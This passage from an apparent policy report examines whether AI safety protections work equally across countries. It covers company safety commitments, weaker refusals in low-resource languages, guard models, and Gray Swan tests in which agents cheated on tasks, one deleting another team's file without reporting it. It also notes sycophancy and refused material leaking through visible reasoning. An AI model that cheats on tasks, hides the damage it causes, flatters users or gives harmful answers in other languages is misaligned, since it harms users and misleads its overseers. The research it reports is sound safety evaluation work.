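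A government could do better with little effort. For example, it could announce that it will restrict medical chatbots if two foreign regulators report the same kind of serious error, or that it will drop a planned rule if the first year of Korean reports shows no problem. Officials would then know which foreign reports to read, and voters could tell whether the government was learning or putting off a decision.

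### Company promises as a substitute for law

Where governments have made no rules, people depend on what the companies have promised. In May 2024, AI companies meeting in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks, set limits on acceptable risk and withhold a model if they couldn't keep within those limits. Twenty companies have signed. These promises apply worldwide, so in principle they protect people in countries that have no AI law.

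The promises have spread beyond the United States and Europe. The Seoul signatories include Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry body. Legislators have also borrowed from the companies. CSIS finds that the American bills that became law were those closest to existing industry practice.

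Naver and G42 went on to publish safety frameworks, but a published framework doesn't show that a company follows it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, examined seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported serious testing for dangers such as biological weapons. The other four were the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek and the American companies Meta and xAI, so the split did not simply follow nationality. The other four may still have run such tests without reporting them.

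The leading AI developers also scored poorly. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites SaferAI's ratings of risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. Campaigners chose the criteria for these grades, but there are no official grades to compare them with.

Anthropic kept the most demanding of the Seoul promises in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. No authority could have forced it to do so at the time. The Commission could now order such a model off the European market, but a country without a comparable law would still depend on the developer's decision. Because the best open-weight models are so close behind, the next such decision may fall to a Chinese developer that has made the same promise but has not yet shown that it tests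 for the danger.

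## Do the safeguards built into AI models work equally well everywhere?

People in countries without AI laws depend on the safeguards that developers build into their models. A hosted chatbot runs on much the same software in every country, so its safeguards are less likely than a car's safety features to be removed for some markets. But the same safeguard can work badly in some places, as Facebook's rules did in Myanmar.

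### Dangerous requests in English and in other languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, mostly using English examples. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach tested how well this training worked in *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text for models to learn from. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of unsafe requests in English but 79% in low-resource languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The 79% includes every request that succeeded in at least one low-resource language, so the rate for a single language was lower. For languages with plenty of text, the figure was below 15%, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

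Those requests were written to imitate people trying to misuse the model. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that models were also about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones when the user had no bad intent. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes a test of four widely used models in ten languages, in which every model gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English.

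The gap has since narrowed. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared several models in English and four low-resource languages. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the rates were generally low, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers gave it 75 harmful requests in each of six languages: English, Tagalog, Swahili, Bengali, Hindi and Yoruba. None of its English answers were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages were (9.3%), including five in Tagalog (6.7%) and eight each in Swahili and Bengali (10.7%). Most of the unsafe answers came from requests that included background text.

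The researchers calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 800. That figure overstates the certainty, because the 375 requests were the same 75 in five translations. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. Software judged the answers, and no native speakers checked its ratings. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 9.3% is a share of deliberately harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary Swahili speaker gets a dangerous answer.

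A low rate of harmful answers may only mean that a model writes a language badly. In the May study, language affected how often the models gave irrelevant or meaningless answers. Suppose a model answers one in ten dangerous requests in Lao, but half of those answers are too garbled to use. A test would find harmful answers to 5% of the requests. If the next version writes fluent Lao and refuses as often as before, the rate rises to 10%.

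*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring which of several fixed answers a model assigns the highest probability, instead of grading what it writes. It tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that agrees with everything may be more dangerous for a lonely teenager than one that answers a forbidden question, but most multilingual safety tests ignore sycophancy because they only check whether a model refuses.

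*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests why refusals carry over poorly. In the models' internal representations, a literal translation of a harmful request was very similar to a version adapted to the local culture, but neither was much like the harmful English requests the models had learned to refuse. A model may therefore understand a request without recognising it as dangerous. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that this mismatch causes the unsafe answers.

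Companies can add a guard model, a separate model that screens requests and answers. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations from English. Translated examples can miss threats and insults that exist only in the local culture. In tests across 28 languages, models acting as judges had trouble with subtle harms such as biased remarks.

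All of these tests compare languages, not countries. A person who writes to a chatbot in English should get the same refusals in Lagos as in London, while someone who writes in Yoruba may get weaker ones in either city.

### Did safety keep pace in Asia?

Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, and Microsoft cites better local-language ability as one of the main reasons. South Korea's share of users grew by 43%, Thailand's by 36% and Japan's by 34%.

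The evidence for better ability comes from knowledge tests. On one benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Microsoft reports no safety scores with these results, so they can't show whether refusals or the handling of distressed users also improved.

Even the evidence on knowledge covers few of the fast-growing countries. The multilingual benchmark that Microsoft cites has 14 languages, including the main language of only three of the 15 countries: Japan, South Korea and El Salvador. It doesn't include Thai, Vietnamese, Lao, Khmer or Mongolian.

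Safety has probably kept pace better in Japanese and Korean than in Lao or Khmer, because Japanese and Korean have far more text to train on. The August literature review cites a study of 12 Indian languages in which safety was consistently weaker in those with fewer resources. In the Llama test, all three Asian languages (Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog) had higher rates of unsafe answers than English, but none is the main language of a country on Microsoft's list.

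### Are cheaper models less safe?

People in two countries may also get different protection because they use different models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

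*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The table compares three Google models, with prices from Deccan Chronicle's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026), the price tracker *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and Levytam's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (2026). Companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word.

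| Model | Released in 2026 | Price per million input tokens | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | $0.75 | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | $1.50 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November | $3.00 | 8.0% |

A ministry whose agents read a billion tokens a month would pay $750 for Flash or $3,000 for Neon, plus a charge for what the agents write. Flash would save it $2,250 a month on input, but agents running on Flash cheated almost eight times as often as those running on Neon in Gray Swan's test.

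Price may not be the cause, though, because Flash also belongs to an older generation than the other two. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less than Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI (2026), and cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. OpenAI had promoted the previous Sol as a cheaper near-match for Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, almost as rarely as Astra. Price is therefore a poor guide to cheating across companies, and a buyer would learn more from a model's own test results.

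Small differences in the ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%. Cheating is also hard to count. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses software to look for it in records of agents' work, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting figures as minimum estimates because the software may miss cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) found mixed evidence on how cheating relates to a model's ability.

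The ranking also depends on the type of danger. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, and that it is working with Nvidia on new tests.

### Do poorer countries use the less safe models?

Gray Swan's data don't show where people use each model, and Microsoft's adoption figures count users of all generative AI products together, so they can't show whether Kenyan companies choose Flash more often than German ones do. Free chatbots probably run on cheaper models in both countries, but people in Kenya are less likely to be able to pay for a better one.

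The clearest national differences are in the use of DeepSeek. Its large market shares in China, Belarus and Russia reflect restrictions on American services more than poverty. Microsoft has estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of other regions, which suggests that a free product matters more where incomes are low. These users mostly open DeepSeek's own chatbot, so the estimates are of little use for studying local firms that download and run open-weight models. Developers can't see how people use downloaded copies, so nobody has a complete record of where they are in use.

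The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, identifies the developers of the worst of them as Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more often than any of the four, so closed models aren't automatically safer.

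### What a local firm gets when it downloads a model

A developer that runs its own model can protect users at several stages. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on training, on safeguards that run while the model answers, and on monitoring and action against accounts after launch. Only the training is built into the model, so a downloaded copy would come without the other protections.

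| Protection | Developer runs the model | Local firm runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present, but weaker in some languages | Present, unless further training has weakened them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs them | Only if the firm adds them |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Developer does it | Only if the firm does it |
| Repairs after an incident | Developer applies them for all users | Only if the firm installs a new version |

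Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5.5 depend on sending cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and biology requests that the company flags to Opus 5. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have to build such a system itself. It could use a guard model, but *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which English-centred guard models became much less accurate on requests fully adapted to African languages.

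Adapting a model for local use can also weaken its safeguards. Training it on local laws or customer questions changes the same parameters that hold its safety training, which can unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. But a local firm may also know which insults and scams are common in its country, and could teach the model to recognise them. Buyers can't tell whether the adapted version is safer without a new test, since results for the original model no longer apply.

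Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, notes that models such as Claude Opus 4.8 come with detailed safety reports, while independent studies of open-weight models barely exist. It found that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Sometimes an open-weight model refused in its visible answer but had already written out the forbidden material in its reasoning. A local app that shows this reasoning would give users what the model had refused to provide. Ubicloud ran the study itself and tested only three open-weight models, but Gray Swan has since added independent results for others.

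### Protections that stop at a border

Companies sometimes give one country a protection that others lack, usually because an authority there demanded it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy. When it restored the service about a month later, it asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission.

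Responding to the scandal over Grok's sexual images in January 2026, X stopped the Grok account in every country from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where that was illegal.

Some protections have to differ between countries. A chatbot that refers a suicidal user to a helpline needs a number that works there, staffed by people who speak the user's language, and some countries have no such service. Somebody also has to keep the numbers up to date, which companies may neglect to do in small markets. Age checks that rely on identity cards fail in countries where many people have none.

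A company's home government can also create differences between countries. The American export controls of June 2026 withheld two Anthropic models, not just a safeguard, from foreigners. This protected people abroad from any harm the models might do, but also denied them the benefits.

### One repair for every country

A company that hosts its model can fix it for every country at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. Users in Uruguay didn't need their government to know about the fault or a technician to install the fix. By contrast, a drug withdrawal can take months to reach every pharmacy, and a new car safety feature can take decades to reach every driver.

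In the learning-window formula, such a repair brings reporting time, T, and response time, R, close to zero. For the chatbot safeguards that failed in long conversations, W was minus 46 months, and detection accounted for 33 of those months. If OpenAI could have repaired the fault as soon as it was detected, W would have been minus 33 months, and people everywhere would have been protected 13 months sooner. The company would still have had to notice the harm first, and a repair tested only in English might not have worked in Bengali.

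The same system can also spread a fault everywhere at once, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Staggered adoption therefore loses its advantage with hosted models unless the company releases an update to a few users first.

If a hospital keeps using a year-old model so that the evidence from past incidents still applies, it gives up some of these repairs. If it rents the model, the developer may still be able to improve the filters around it. If it runs a downloaded copy, its own staff have to learn about the fault and install a corrected version.
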